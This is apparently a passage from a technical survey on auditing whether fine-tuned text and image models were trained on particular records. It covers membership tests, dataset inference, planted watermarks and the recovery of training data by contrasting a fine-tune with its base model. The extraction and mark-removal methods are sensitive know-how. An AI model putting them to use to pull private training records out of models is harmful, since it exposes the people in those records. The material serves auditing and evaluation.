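| Model | Full fine-tune, 1% FPR | Adapter, 1% FPR | Full fine-tune, 0.1% FPR | Adapter, 0.1% FPR |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 82.6% | 1.5% | 33.1% | 0.1% |
| GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion) | 98.6% | 7.7% | 96.1% | 1.1% |
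| Llama-2 (7 billion) | 99.0% | 17.6% | 98.1% | 4.3% |

In this experiment, an auditor with the right base model can identify nearly every training record of a fully fine-tuned model of reasonable size, with few false positives. With adapters, the same test misses most records, and on the smallest model it does barely better than chance. All the adapters had rank 16, so the table does not show how rank affects detection.

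The adapter columns also suggest that larger models leak more, but Ran and colleagues found that the risk on AG News rose with model size up to about a billion parameters and then fell within model families. They lowered the rank for larger models to keep the number of trained weights constant, whereas the adapter columns use a fixed rank of 16, which gives larger models more trained weights. This may explain the disagreement, but neither team tested it.

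Short records are more likely to be wrongly flagged. In a separate experiment with texts of varying length, Ilić and colleagues found that wrongly flagged records averaged 94 tokens, compared with 363 for all held-out records. An auditor who sets a threshold on long articles and applies it to short messages should therefore expect a higher false positive rate than the one stated.

### Why fine-tuning data leaks more

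Tests on pre-training data, the huge collections that developers train base models on, have done much worse. Ran and colleagues and Ilić and colleagues both cite a benchmark on which the tests perform almost at chance when members and non-members come from the same source, rather than from before and after a cut-off date.

One reason for the contrast is dataset size. Each medical question was one of 8,000 in the fine-tuning data, and the model trained on it three times. A page in a pre-training collection is a far smaller share of the data, and the model may train on it only once. Fine-tuning records can be detected without repetition, however. After one epoch of full fine-tuning on XSum, the test by Ilić and colleagues detected 54.1% of the training records at a 1% false-positive rate, rising to 90.2% after three epochs. Detection weakened only gradually when they enlarged the training set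 from 10,000 to 250,000 records.

The other reason is that the auditor of a fine-tune usually has a checkpoint from just before the fine-tuning. Outsiders normally have no equivalent for pre-training. When Banaei and colleagues used a close reference model for the last stage of pre-training, they could detect some individual documents from that stage too.

### Fine-tuned image generators

Most image generators are diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from pictures. For these models, the equivalent of the loss score is found by adding noise to a candidate image and measuring how well the model predicts that noise, given the caption. *Probing Local Conditional Fit for Diffusion Model Membership Inference* (Cha, Murata and colleagues, 2026) reports that this score performs near chance early in fine-tuning. The paper's alternative test compares the noise predicted under the original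 caption with the noise predicted under other captions, then checks whether a small move from the first prediction towards the others would reduce the error. The move helps less for a training image, because the model has already fitted that image and caption together. This test can distinguish training images from other images early in fine-tuning.

*Noise as a Probe* (2026) and *Enhancing Membership Inference Attacks on Diffusion Models from a Frequency-Domain Perspective* (2025) both measure detection at a 1% false-positive rate on fine-tunes of Stable Diffusion v1-4, with training and held-out images from the same source. Their held-out sets range from 417 Pokémon pictures to 2,500 photographs. A 1% rate allows about four false positives in the smallest set and 25 in the largest, so one unusual picture can shift the threshold and noticeably change the reported detection rate. Neither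 set is large enough to establish a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

The first of these tests works backwards from a candidate image to a starting noise, then runs the generator from that noise. For abuse images, this would conflict with the legal ban on generating them. A test that only measures prediction error avoids this problem.

### Near neighbours of training records

Random held-out records are not the hardest innocent records to classify. A trainer who used one photograph of a person may never have used another from the same session, and a test may flag both. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, turned this into a courtroom scenario:

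1. An auditor gives the judge a list of records that the trainer allegedly used, with evidence that the test has a low false-positive rate on the auditor's own data.
2. The trainer searches a public dataset for records that closely resemble those on the list but were certainly not in the training set. The trainer can find them by comparing the model's internal representations, without knowing which test the auditor used.
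3. The judge applies the auditor's test to these neighbours and dismisses the case if it wrongly flags far more of them than the auditor claimed.

Rezaei and Liu tried this on small image classifiers. On one CIFAR-10 model, the false-positive rate of the likelihood-ratio attack rose from 0.034% on the auditor's data to about 1.1% on the neighbours, a factor of 32. For another test that corrects for each record's difficulty, the rate rose from 0.003% to roughly 5%, a factor of 1,842. The second factor is imprecise because 0.003% is about one image in 33,000. The trainer could also generate similar images or make invisible changes to images the model wasn't trained on, and these often raised the rate.

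The multiples make the error rates seem worse than they are. A test that flags 1.1% of close neighbours might be acceptable if the auditor had claimed that rate to begin with. The figures also may not apply to adapters, because the classifiers were badly overfitted. The CIFAR-10 model above was right on 97% of its training images but only 58% of new ones. Still, the objection to the auditor's comparison group is sound. Rezaei and Liu compare the problem with firearm matching, where the measured error rate rose from 0.02% to 1.5% once examiners could no longer assume that the right gun was among the samples.

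They conclude that current tests are better at showing that a model learned a particular group of records than at identifying which record the trainer used. They would let a test guide an investigation but not decide a case alone. If a hospital's notes follow a common template, the held-out set should therefore include similar notes from other hospitals.

*LoRA as Oracle* (Arazzi and Nocera, 2026) tests whether a model was trained on a batch of candidate records by training a new adapter on them and measuring the size and direction of the weight change. If the model has already learned the material, the change should be small and closely aligned with the existing weights. On CIFAR-10 models, this method separated training batches from others with AUCs of 0.94 to 0.98, but using the model's loss alone did as well or better, at 0.97 to 1.00. On CIFAR-100, the adapter method's AUC fell to between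 0.57 and 0.84, while the AUC using loss was 1.00.

Arazzi and Nocera found that the weight changes for training images and unseen images of the same class were indistinguishable in size. Images from unfamiliar categories needed larger changes. The method therefore detects whether a model is familiar with a kind of content, and Arazzi and Nocera say they are not proposing a membership test. Detecting familiarity might still be useful to a hub that cares about kinds of content, although the familiarity could come from the base model.

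### Limiting false discoveries

To limit the share of innocent records among those flagged, *Membership Inference Attacks with False Discovery Rate Control* adds a correction to existing tests. It uses a calibration set of n records that the trainer certainly did not use, and gives each candidate a p-value:

p = (1 + number of calibration records that look at least as much like members) / (1 + n)

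The method then sorts the T candidates from the lowest p-value to the highest. To adjust the p-value in position t, it multiplies the p-value in each position m, from t onwards, by T/m and takes the smallest result, capped at 1. The auditor flags each candidate whose adjusted p-value is at most α. Under the method's assumptions, the expected share of flagged candidates that were not in the training data is then at most α. In a test with the likelihood-ratio attack on CIFAR-10, where half of the candidates were not in the training data and α was 15%, the measured share was 14.5%.

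The correction would be particularly useful to an innocent trainer. If none of 1,000 candidates was in the training data, every flag is a false discovery, so the chance that the auditor flags any of them is at most α.

This protection requires a large calibration set. To flag just one of 1,000 candidates at α = 10%, the auditor needs a p-value of 0.0001, which takes at least 9,999 calibration records. If 50 candidates stand out together, a p-value of 0.005 is enough for each, and 199 calibration records could suffice.

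The guarantee also depends on exchangeability, meaning that a candidate record that was not used in training must be statistically interchangeable with the calibration records. The near neighbours in Rezaei and Liu's scenario violate this, because the trainer chose them for their resemblance to training records. The researchers tested the correction only on image classifiers, so its error rates on adapters have not been measured.

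## Controlled tests on whole datasets

A newspaper that suspects a developer of training on its archive can pool the scores of many articles instead of trying to prove that any one article was used. The reliability of the result depends on how closely the held-out articles used for comparison match the suspect ones.

### How dataset inference works

Dataset inference began with image classifiers, and Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Dataset Inference*, extended it to large language models. Their version has four steps:

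1. The owner supplies suspect records, which the trainer may have used, and held-out records from the same source, which the trainer cannot have seen. The auditor splits each set into halves A and B.
2. The auditor computes 52 membership scores for every record, including loss, Min-K% and the effect of rewording the text.
3. On half A, a linear regression learns to predict 0 for suspect records and 1 for held-out ones. Scores that separate the two sets get large weights.
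4. The auditor applies those weights to half B, so that each record has a single number, and runs a one-sided t-test of whether the suspect records have the lower average.

Half B is necessary because a regression on 52 scores will always produce some combination that separates the two sets in half A by luck. That combination should not separate them in half B unless the sets really differ.

Learning how much weight to give each score matters because no single score works on every kind of text. Maini and colleagues found that a score based on replacing words with synonyms did well on philosophy papers but worse than chance on biomedical abstracts.

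The researchers tested the method on Pythia, a family of models trained on the Pile, a public text collection with randomly chosen held-out portions. Using 1,000 training records and 1,000 held-out records, the test on the largest model gave a p-value below 0.1 for all 20 parts of the Pile, and often below 10⁻³⁰. For more than half of the parts, about 100 records were enough. The researchers also compared two sets of 500 held-out records with each other and got no false positives. Twenty tests without a false positive are still compatible with a false-positive rate of up to 14%, at 95% confidence.

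### How weak scores add up

Suppose a score has an AUC of only 0.55 on single records. If the scores of both groups follow normal curves with the same spread, this corresponds to a gap between the averages, measured in standard deviations, of

d = √2 · Φ⁻¹(AUC) = 1.414 × 0.126 ≈ 0.18

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With n independent records a side, the standard error of the difference is √(2/n) standard deviations, so the expected test statistic is

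z = d · √(n/2)

With 1,000 records per side, z is about 4 and the p-value is about 0.00004. With 100 per side, z is about 1.3 and the p-value is about 0.1.

If the trainer used only a fifth of the archive, the average gap also falls to a fifth, and 1,000 records give a z of only 0.8. The newspaper would need 25,000 records on each side to bring z back to 4.

The same formula applies to a model that wasn't trained on the suspect articles. If those articles are a little more formulaic than the held-out ones, and that alone shifts their average score by 0.18 standard deviations, 1,000 records a side again give a z of about 4. Adding records makes the problem worse. A mismatch of 0.05 standard deviations, which corresponds to an AUC of 0.514, is too small to notice by reading the articles. It gives a z of 1.1 with 1,000 records a side, but 3.5 with 10,000, or a p-value of about 0.0002.

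Maini and colleagues showed how large such a mismatch can be. They compared two sets of Wikipedia passages that Pythia had never trained on, one of which came from articles written after 2023. Min-K% separated the two sets with an AUC of 0.7. At that AUC, comparing 1,000 records from each set would give a z above 16. The researchers therefore require the held-out set to come from the same distribution as the suspect set and to have stayed private. They suggest using unpublished drafts, although Zhang and colleagues object that drafts differ from finished texts.

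Dataset inference can give a false positive even when the held-out set comes from a random split of one person's writing. In *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025), Zhao, Maini and colleagues shuffled 1,400 posts by a single blogger and fine-tuned a small Pythia model on 450 of them. They then ran dataset inference on posts kept out of training, using other unused posts as the held-out set. The test wrongly reported training every time, with p = 0.002 at five passages per post and p < 0.001 at ten or more. A classifier given only the text could barely distinguish the groups, with an AUC of 0.52 at five passages per post and 0.59 at 25.

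Zhao and colleagues blame differences in topic between posts. The t-test is probably also partly at fault, because it counts every passage as an independent observation, but passages from the same post resemble each other. If the scores of 25 passages from the same post have a correlation of 0.1, the true variance of their average is 3.4 times the value the test uses, and a reported z of 4 should be only about 2.2. Counting each post once would correct this but would leave far fewer observations.

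### Generating the held-out set

Zhao and colleagues' solution is to generate the held-out set. They cut the owner's documents into passages of at most 64 tokens, shuffle the passages, and fine-tune a generator on most of them. They then give the generator the first half of each remaining passage, and it writes a new second half. The real endings form the suspect set and the generated endings the held-out set, so each pair shares the same opening.

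Asking GPT-4 to paraphrase the suspect passages did not work. A small classifier could tell the paraphrases from the real passages with an AUC of 0.99, partly because the paraphrases overused words such as "remarkable" and "moreover". The AUC for the generated endings was 0.52.

Since 0.52 is still enough to cause false positives, the method adds a correction with two classifiers. One uses only the text to estimate the probability that an ending is generated. The other also uses the suspect model's membership scores. For each pair, the auditor calculates how much higher each classifier rates the generated ending than the real one. Suppose the average difference is 0.04 for the text-only classifier and 0.07 for the other. The method attributes the extra 0.03 to training, and a t-test checks whether it could be due to chance.

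Generated text also tends to be simpler than human text, so its loss is lower under any model. An unrestricted regression could therefore give loss a negative weight and wrongly flag a model that never trained on the data, so the method forces all the weights to be positive. If an auditor uses generated text without correcting for this bias, it can also hide training that did happen. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Data Provenance in LLM Fine-tuning via Intrinsic Distributional Fingerprints*, fine-tuned an adapter on patients' conversations with doctors and compared them with conversations written by ChatGPT. The ChatGPT conversations looked more like training data than the real ones because they were easier to predict.

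On the blog posts, the corrected test gave p = 0.01 for an adapter's training posts after one epoch and p = 0.13 for unused posts. Without the correction, both p-values were below 0.001. On a Pythia model with a billion parameters, the test identified the training data from all 16 parts of the Pile that the researchers tried, at p ≤ 0.04. It gave no false positives on the 16 unused sets at a threshold of 0.05, but four of them had p-values between 0.06 and 0.09, so the false-positive rate would have been 25% at the threshold of 0.1 that Maini and colleagues used.

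### A test without a held-out set

Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, avoid the held-out set altogether. Their test, CoDeC, measures how well the model predicts a record on its own, and then how well it predicts the same record after reading another one from the same dataset. A model new to a hospital's notes can learn the layout and abbreviations from the extra note, so its predictions usually improve. If the trainer already used such notes, the extra one adds little and may disrupt memorised wording. The CoDeC score is the share of records for which the extra example makes the predictions worse:

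S = (records whose average log-probability falls) / (all records)

Zawalski and colleagues treat scores above 80% as a warning sign. Across 13 models with public training data, CoDeC separated training datasets from unseen ones with an AUC of 0.999, compared with 0.757 for plain loss. But the unseen datasets were newer and often of a different kind, so this comparison has the same weakness as the Wikipedia one. A better-controlled experiment measured the same datasets before and after fine-tuning, and the score rose above 90% each time.

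Fine-tuning a model on part of MMLU, a general-knowledge exam for language models, also raised the score for MMLU questions that were not used in training. Zawalski and colleagues accept that a high score does not prove that a dataset was in the training data.

### The tests on real models

Most of the experiments so far come from the researchers who proposed each test. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert, 2026) is an outside check. It applied dataset inference, the synthetic held-out method and CoDeC to 25 models whose training data could be established, including medical and Polish fine-tunes. The tests were correct in 201 of 335 evaluations (60%).

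Many of those evaluations used data the model had not been trained on, so a useful baseline is an auditor who always answers "not trained" without looking at the model. The last column follows from the study's own labels.

| Test | Correct answers | Correct if always "not trained" |
|---|---:|---:|
| Dataset inference | 105 of 144 | 96 of 144 |
| Synthetic held-out set | 25 of 47 | 28 of 47 |
| CoDeC | 71 of 144 | 96 of 144 |
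| Total | 201 of 335 | 220 of 335 |

CoDeC's total of correct answers is lower because scores between 60% and 80% count as inconclusive. Only dataset inference got more right than a baseline that always answers "not used". It flagged 23 of the 48 datasets used in training and 14 of the 96 that were not, a false-positive rate of 15%.

All 14 false positives come from three datasets, and on those three the test flagged every innocent model. Six were on OLMo 2, an openly documented family of language models. Its developer did not train it on MMLU or on DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark, yet dataset inference flagged both at all three model sizes. Zarzecki and colleagues used each benchmark's test questions as the held-out set for its training questions, and suspect that the two differ in difficulty or style. The other eight false positives were on preference data used to align the Polish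 models. The test flagged none of the remaining 82 innocent cases. An innocent trainer's risk of being flagged therefore depends almost entirely on whether the accuser's held-out set matches the suspected training set.

The test also missed a lot of real training data. All seven medical models were trained on MedQA, the exam questions from the previous section, but dataset inference didn't detect this in any of them. It was right for four of the seven on MedMCQA, another set of medical exam questions, and in one of 12 cases for the instruction data behind the Polish models. Zarzecki and colleagues point to the small size of these datasets, since some comparisons had only about 1,150 records on each side.

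Mismatch may also have hidden some of the MedQA training. Two of the medical models had p-values of 0.98 and 0.99, which means the held-out questions looked more like training data than the questions the trainers had used. Such high p-values would be unusual by chance, but would be expected if the held-out questions were easier to predict.

An auditor who has the base model might do better than these results suggest. Zarzecki and colleagues ran every test with default settings and used only a few simple scores, such as loss and Min-K%, without subtracting the base model's scores. These choices may also explain why their version missed the web pages in the Pile at all four model sizes they tried, although Maini and colleagues had detected them on a larger model.

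The synthetic held-out method failed on Pythia when it had only 2,000 texts per dataset. It was right in 12 of 32 cases, identified none of the 16 training sets, and wrongly flagged a held-out set of forum posts at all four model sizes. The generator had too little text to learn from, so the text-only classifier could tell real endings from generated ones with an AUC between 0.79 and 0.90, and this difference hid any trace of training. Zarzecki and colleagues then repeated the test with the endings that Zhao and colleagues had released, which came from generators trained on nearly all of each part of the Pile. The text-only AUC fell to between 0.51 and 0.57, and the test was right in 23 of 32 cases. It identified seven of the 16 training sets and wrongly flagged no held-out sets. A hospital with 2,000 short notes would have too little data, as in the first test.

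CoDeC could not identify which part of a dataset the trainer had used. On the Pile, it flagged all 16 training sets and all 16 held-out sets. Its scores also varied with model size. OLMo 2's developer trained every size of the model on the training questions of GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, but the score was 86% for the smallest model, 56% for the middle one and 17% for the largest. Both versions of MedGemma, Google's medical model, scored 0% on the MedQA questions used to train them. Formatting is one possible reason. Zawalski and colleagues found that adding labels or changing the spacing lowers the score even for training data, and an auditor usually does not know what template the trainer used.

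Zarzecki and colleagues also tested Google's Gemma 3, Alibaba's Qwen 3 and Meta's Llama 3.2. The tests flagged most of these models on at least some benchmarks, but the developers have not fully disclosed their training data, so nobody can say which flags are right.

### What a p-value below 0.1 means

If the held-out set matches perfectly, an ordinary test with a p-value threshold of 0.1 wrongly flags one innocent model in ten. Suppose a publisher tests 200 fine-tunes, ten of which were trained on its archive, and the test catches nine of them. It will also flag about 19 of the 190 innocent ones, so about two thirds of the accusations will be false. The probability that a trainer is innocent also depends on how many of the tested models were trained on the archive, so it can't be read directly from the p-value.

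The threshold in the original method is stricter than it looks. Maini and colleagues repeat the test on ten random splits and combine the results:

p = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₁₀)

If every split gives a p-value of 0.01, the combined value is 0.096, so the individual values must average about 0.01 or less to pass. With a matched held-out set, the false-positive rate is then at most about 2%, however strongly the ten splits depend on one another. Zarzecki and colleagues apply the same threshold to the synthetic method but average the p-values of three runs, which gives less protection against false positives. They first planned to use 0.05 but raised the threshold, partly because the p-values for real training data were so high. Choosing a threshold after seeing the results for models known to have trained on the data is reasonable in a benchmark, but a court should not accept a threshold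 that an accuser chose this way.

No threshold helps when the sets do not match. Dataset inference flagged the alignment data on all 11 Polish models, with p-values that round to zero, even though five of them were base models that had never trained on it. The chat versions had trained on it, so they count as correct detections, but the test would evidently have flagged them even if they had not.

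Running the same test on the base model would have exposed the problem, and anyone auditing a fine-tune can do this. But a fine-tune can show a misleading gap even when its base model shows none. Suppose a hospital's suspect notes are mostly about heart disease and its held-out notes mostly about skin conditions. Fine-tuning on another hospital's cardiology notes could then produce such a gap. A stronger check is to train comparison models on permitted data from the same field and run the test on each. If the suspect model's result is more extreme than those of all 99 comparison models, the p-value is 0.01, provided that the suspect model would be interchangeable with them if it had not been trained on the suspect data.

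### Tests that use only the model's answers

Some dataset tests need only the text a model produces, not its probabilities. They are designed for commercial services, but their false-positive rates are also relevant to open-weight models. In *Hey, That's My Data! Token-Only Dataset Inference in Large Language Models* (Xiong, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the auditor fine-tunes the suspect model on part of the disputed dataset and measures how much its answers change on the rest. The change tends to be larger if the model had already trained on the dataset. The auditor still needs a held-out set to know how large a change is normal.

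Xiong and colleagues tried this method on 22 parts of the Pile with four models. At p < 0.1, it gave two false positives in 88 tests on data the models had not been trained on, but it missed seven of the 22 training sets on the smallest Pythia model they tested. The tests used pre-training data and perfectly matched held-out sets, so they do not show how well the method works when the held-out set doesn't match.

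Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM*, use comparison models instead of held-out records. They take five models that were not trained on the disputed dataset and fine-tune a copy of each on it. They then select the questions for which fine-tuning moved all five models' answers clearly closer to the dataset's answers. They infer that the suspect model was trained on the dataset if its answers to most of these questions are closer to those of the fine-tuned copies than to those of the originals.

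The evaluation covered four public instruction datasets and included real fine-tunes from Hugging Face. The test made no errors on 80 models trained on the datasets or on 80 trained on unrelated data. Zhou and colleagues then tried a harder check for false positives. They split each dataset in two, fine-tuned models on one half, and tested whether those models had been trained on the other. The test wrongly flagged five of the 80, or about 6%. Adding more comparison models with more varied designs reduced the errors to two, but often left fewer than 50 questions on which to base the decision.

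## Planted marks and recovered training examples

Dataset inference gave false positives when the owner's held-out records differed from the suspect ones. An owner can avoid this by drawing the comparison group at random before publishing anything. An owner who did not prepare may still have good evidence if the model reproduces a long, unusual passage from the records.

### The draw

Suppose a publisher generates 1,000 random strings, picks one by lot and hides it in the code of its web pages. It keeps the other 999 private. When a suspicious fine-tune appears, the publisher measures the model's loss on all 1,000 strings and calculates

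p = (strings with a loss at least as low as the published one, counting itself) / (all strings in the draw)

If the published string has the lowest loss, p = 1/1,000 = 0.001.

As with the nine-digit number in the earlier example, drawing the string at random limits the false-positive rate for any model. Zhang and colleagues show that this holds even for a model that happens to behave oddly on one particular string, because the oddity causes a false positive only if the publisher drew that string.

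The publisher must record its choice before looking at the model, because a publisher that picks the top-ranked option afterwards can always get p = 0.001. It should also run the test on the base model, because that model's developer may have collected the same pages.

A publisher that plans to test many fine-tunes needs to draw its string at random from a larger set. With 1,000 possible strings, the published one would rank first by chance in about five of 5,000 fine-tunes that weren't trained on the publisher's data. With a million, the expected number falls to 0.005.

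### Random strings and invented facts

Wei, Wang and Jia developed this test for pre-training data in *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks* (2024). They trained small models on text in which some documents ended with the same random string. Detection improved quickly as they marked more documents, but little beyond 200. Longer strings worked better because averaging over more characters reduces how much unused strings differ by chance. When the researchers enlarged the training set while keeping the number of marked documents at 256, a 70-million-parameter model retained less of the mark, but a 410-million-parameter model retained almost as much as before.

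The researchers also tested BLOOM-176B, a large public model, without planting anything. Its training data contains cryptographic hashes, which look like random strings, so they compared the model's loss on these hashes with its loss on new random strings of the same length. They could reliably detect hashes that occurred more than 90 times, with a false-positive rate below 5%. One long hash stood out by ten standard deviations after only 12 occurrences, but two others that occurred many times gave weak results because the copies were all in the same document. An owner should therefore spread a mark over many documents.

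Reporting results in standard deviations can make the evidence seem more exact than it is. Ten standard deviations correspond to a tiny p-value only if the losses follow a normal distribution far into the tail. Without that assumption, a comparison with 999 unused strings cannot give a p-value below 0.001.

*Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge* (2025) uses invented facts as marks, for example that a dish called Heritage Pie comes from Argentina and contains turkey. The test compares the model's loss on the planted fact with its loss on 1,000 randomly generated alternatives. Invented facts look more like ordinary text than random strings do, but they add false information to the owner's documents. The owner also has to choose the details at random, because even a model that wasn't trained on the marked documents may have lower loss on a plausible-sounding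 combination.

Copyright traps are artificial sentences that an author repeats in a document to make it easier to test whether a model was trained on that document. Wei et al. and Zhang et al. both object that the original proposal does not limit the test's false-positive rate. An author could fix this by drawing the trap from a set of similar sentences and ranking it against the unused ones.

### Marks in fine-tuning data

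In *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique*, Li, Eichler and colleagues (2025) tested marks on adapters for Llama-2 7B and Mistral 7B. Their marks are made of invisible characters, divided into a cue and a reply. The auditor gives the model a passage containing the cue and checks whether the model continues with the reply.

In the main test, 40 of 1,000 training documents carried the mark, or 60 for Mistral on blog posts. The test detected 29 of 30 marks (96.7%), and none of the 99 unused marks produced a reply across more than 100,000 attempts. Li and colleagues report this as a false-positive rate of 0%, but drawing one mark from 100 only guarantees a rate of at most 1%.

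Detection depended more on the number of marked documents than on their share of the training data. Mistral gave the reply to 3.9% of prompts after training on 30 marked news articles and to 77.2% after training on 50. Adding unmarked documents did not consistently weaken detection, even when marked ones made up only 0.25% of the training data.

The single missed mark suggests that some of the paper's other estimates are too optimistic. With 40 marked news articles, Mistral gave the reply to 29.8% of prompts on average. Li and colleagues calculate from this that the chance of no prompt producing the reply is about 10⁻²⁵, but this happened with one of the five marks. The calculation treats prompts as independent, when success probably depends on the mark and the training run too. An owner therefore can't count on extra prompts to reveal a mark that the model failed to learn.

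In *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection*, Huang, Chaudhuri and Wang (2026) mark 1,000 benchmark questions. They draw 250 word pairs at random, then have a language model edit the questions so that the paired words appear together more often. In one question about protecting animal habitats, the edits added "people" and "planet".

The researchers test a suspect model by having it write 20,000 questions and counting how many of the secret pairs occur together unusually often. Suppose 2% of all candidate pairs pass the threshold for "unusually often". About five of the 250 secret pairs should then pass by chance, and if 14 do, the p-value is about 0.0006. This p-value is exact for the same reason as in the publisher's draw. When the researchers tried 1,000 random sets of pairs on each of two unmarked models, the false-positive rate generally stayed at or below the chosen level.

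On adapters of rank 64, the test detected the mark in 58 of 60 runs at a 5% false-positive rate. In those runs, the training data consisted entirely of marked questions. The researchers then mixed one marked benchmark with abstracts of research papers and got these median p-values:

| Model | Marked questions only | 3.3% of tokens marked | 1.6% | 0.7% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-3.2 3B | 0.008 | 0.044 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
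| Llama-3 8B | 0.002 | 0.0005 | 0.0009 | 0.014 |
| Gemma-2 2B | 0.00004 | 0.009 | 0.021 | 0.19 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0.00000003 | 0.0004 | 0.024 | 0.048 |

With a false-positive rate of 1%, the median run at 1.6% would count as a detection only for Llama-3 8B. The median run at 0.7% would not count as a detection for any of the four models.

A random draw guarantees the false-positive rate only if the statistical test accounts for how the draw was made. In *STAMP Your Content* (2025), the owner makes several watermarked rewordings of a dataset, publishes one and keeps the others private. A t-test then checks whether the model predicts the published wording better than the private ones. When Huang and colleagues ran this test with eight private versions on models that had never seen the data, its false-positive rate reached 15.8% at a nominal 5%. Each version uses one random key for all its documents,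 so one version can be slightly easier to predict throughout. A t-test that treats every document as independent evidence will count this difference as a sign of training. Ranking the published version against the private ones would be valid, but with eight private versions the p-value could never be lower than 1/9, or about 0.11.

### Watermarked outputs of another model

A company that forbids customers to train on its model's outputs can watermark those outputs as the model generates them. A common watermark uses a secret key and the preceding tokens to select a "green" part of the vocabulary, then makes the green tokens slightly more likely. A model trained on the text learns some of the same bias toward green tokens.

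Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, fine-tuned a Llama model with 7 billion parameters on 100,000 instructions and answers from another Llama model. Their test for open-weight models feeds watermarked text to the suspect model and checks how often its predicted next token is green, meaning one the watermark favors. When 5% of the training data was watermarked, the test gave a p-value below 10⁻⁵. The company does not need to know which of its outputs were used for training. Even when only 0.1% of its stored outputs were in the training data, the typical p-value was about 10⁻⁶.

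The p-value is valid only if the test counts each sequence of tokens once. The key always classifies the same sequence the same way, so counting repetitions would exaggerate the evidence. The test also skips sequences that appear in the text it feeds to the model, because the model may copy them.

*Leave No TRACE* (2025) detects watermarked training data from a model's answers alone, focusing on positions where the next word is hard to predict. In a comparison by Huang and colleagues, it detected 36 of 60 marked datasets at the 5% level. An auditor with the weights can read the model's predictions directly, as Sander and colleagues do. In the same comparison, their method gave median p-values below 0.003 for the two larger models on all three benchmarks, but for Llama-3.2 3B it failed to detect two of the three at the 5% level.

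### Where marks do not help

The owner must add a mark before the trainer collects the data, so marks are no use for most illegal material already in circulation. But some existing records contain a usable random element, as BLOOM's training data did. If a hospital assigned its patient numbers at random, it could compare the model's loss on a real number with its loss on unused ones. This would work only if the real number appeared often enough in the training data for the model to learn it.

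A trainer who knows about a mark may be able to remove it, for instance by deleting invisible characters or having another model rewrite the text. Removal causes missed detections but does not raise the false-positive rate. Anyone who discovers a published mark can also paste it into unrelated data, which is a more serious problem for an innocent trainer. Li and colleagues do not claim to protect against this.

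### Using the base model to recover training data

Recovery does not require the owner to have prepared anything. The auditor has the model generate text or images and uses the base model to emphasize what fine-tuning added. The method treats the fine-tune as a blend of the base model and the new data:

fine-tune ∝ base^(1−λ) × data^λ

Here λ is between 0 and 1 and grows with the amount of training. Rearranging gives an estimate of the new data's distribution:

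log data = (1 + β) log fine-tune − β log base + constant, with β = (1 − λ)/λ

Suppose both models give an ordinary word a probability of 40% at some point in a sentence. The base model gives an unusual drug name 0.1%, and the fine-tune gives it 10%. With β = 1, each word's new weight is its fine-tuned probability squared, divided by its base probability. That is 0.4 for the ordinary word and 10 for the drug name, so the drug name goes from a quarter as likely as the ordinary word under the fine-tune to 25 times as likely.

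The blend is an approximation, and the fine-tune might not produce the resulting samples by itself. *Diff Mining* (2026) uses a similar difference between models to list the tokens that fine-tuning made more likely, which can suggest a subject but does not recover training examples.

### Recovered images

In *Leveraging Model Guidance to Extract Training Data from Personalized Diffusion Models*, Wu, Zhang and Wu (2024) apply this idea to image generators with a method called FineXtract. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion v1.4 on ten paintings by each of 20 artists and on four to six photographs of each of 30 objects. They also tested ten fine-tuned models from Hugging Face whose training images were available.

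They used DreamBooth, a method that changes most of the model's parameters, and LoRA. An automatic copy detector scored how closely each training image resembled the recovered images, from 0 to 1. The table gives the share of training images with a match above 0.7 (strict) and above 0.6 (loose):

| Training images | DreamBooth, strict | DreamBooth, loose | LoRA, strict | LoRA, loose |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
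| Paintings | 6% | 22% | 1% | 5% |
| Objects | 25% | 45% | 4% | 18% |
| Hugging Face models | 13% | 38% | 2% | 11% |

Wu and colleagues summarize their results as recovering about 20% of the images in most cases, which is too optimistic for adapters. At the strict threshold, their method recovered roughly six of about 150 object photographs across all 30 adapters. Using the base model does help. At the loose threshold, their method found 18% of these photographs, while the best method without the base model found only 5%.

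The test conditions also favoured recovery. The researchers assumed that the auditor knows the training caption, and they set the number of recovered images equal to the number of training images. Recovery became harder with larger training sets, so an auditor would probably recover a smaller share of the images from an adapter trained on hundreds of them.

These figures are detection rates and give little information about false positives. An auditor without the training images can't tell which recovered pictures are copies, and most of those recovered from adapters aren't. An owner with a candidate photograph can look for a match, but a loose match may come from another photograph of the same object. To measure how often that happens, the owner would need to compare the recovered pictures with similar photographs the trainer did not use.

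### Recovered text

*Reading the Finetuning Prior* (Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues, 2026) applies the same formula to language models in a method called Contrastive Decoding Diffing. The method needs only the next-token probabilities of both models. The auditor does not have to guess the subject, because the prompts contain at most one common word.

The tests covered 20 adapters, made by training four models of 1 to 32 billion parameters on each of five collections of synthetic documents. Each collection presented mostly false claims as fact. One described a 12–0 vote by a US advisory committee to recommend the drug Relyvrio, and another advised baking cakes at 450°F.

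One AI model summarized the recovered text, and a separate grading run compared the summary with the planted claims. A score of 4 out of 5 required two to four specific details, such as names or numbers, and a 5 required at least five details. The average score was 4 or more for 16 of the 20 adapters. Three of the four failures involved the largest model. All 20 adapters reached 4 when a different AI model wrote the summaries, so the result depends partly on which model writes them.

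Subtracting the base model raised the average score most for the 32-billion-parameter model, from 1.82 to 3.49. For a 1-billion-parameter model, the score rose from 3.71 to 4.31.

The scores count recovered details, not the share of training documents recovered. All 20 adapters had trained on the planted claims, so the experiment gives no false-positive rate. The grading rules allow minor invented details, which is reasonable for identifying a subject but risky for accusing a trainer of using a particular record. Some of the details would also be weak evidence by themselves. For example, Relyvrio's chemical name is real, so the base model could have produced it without the fine-tuning.

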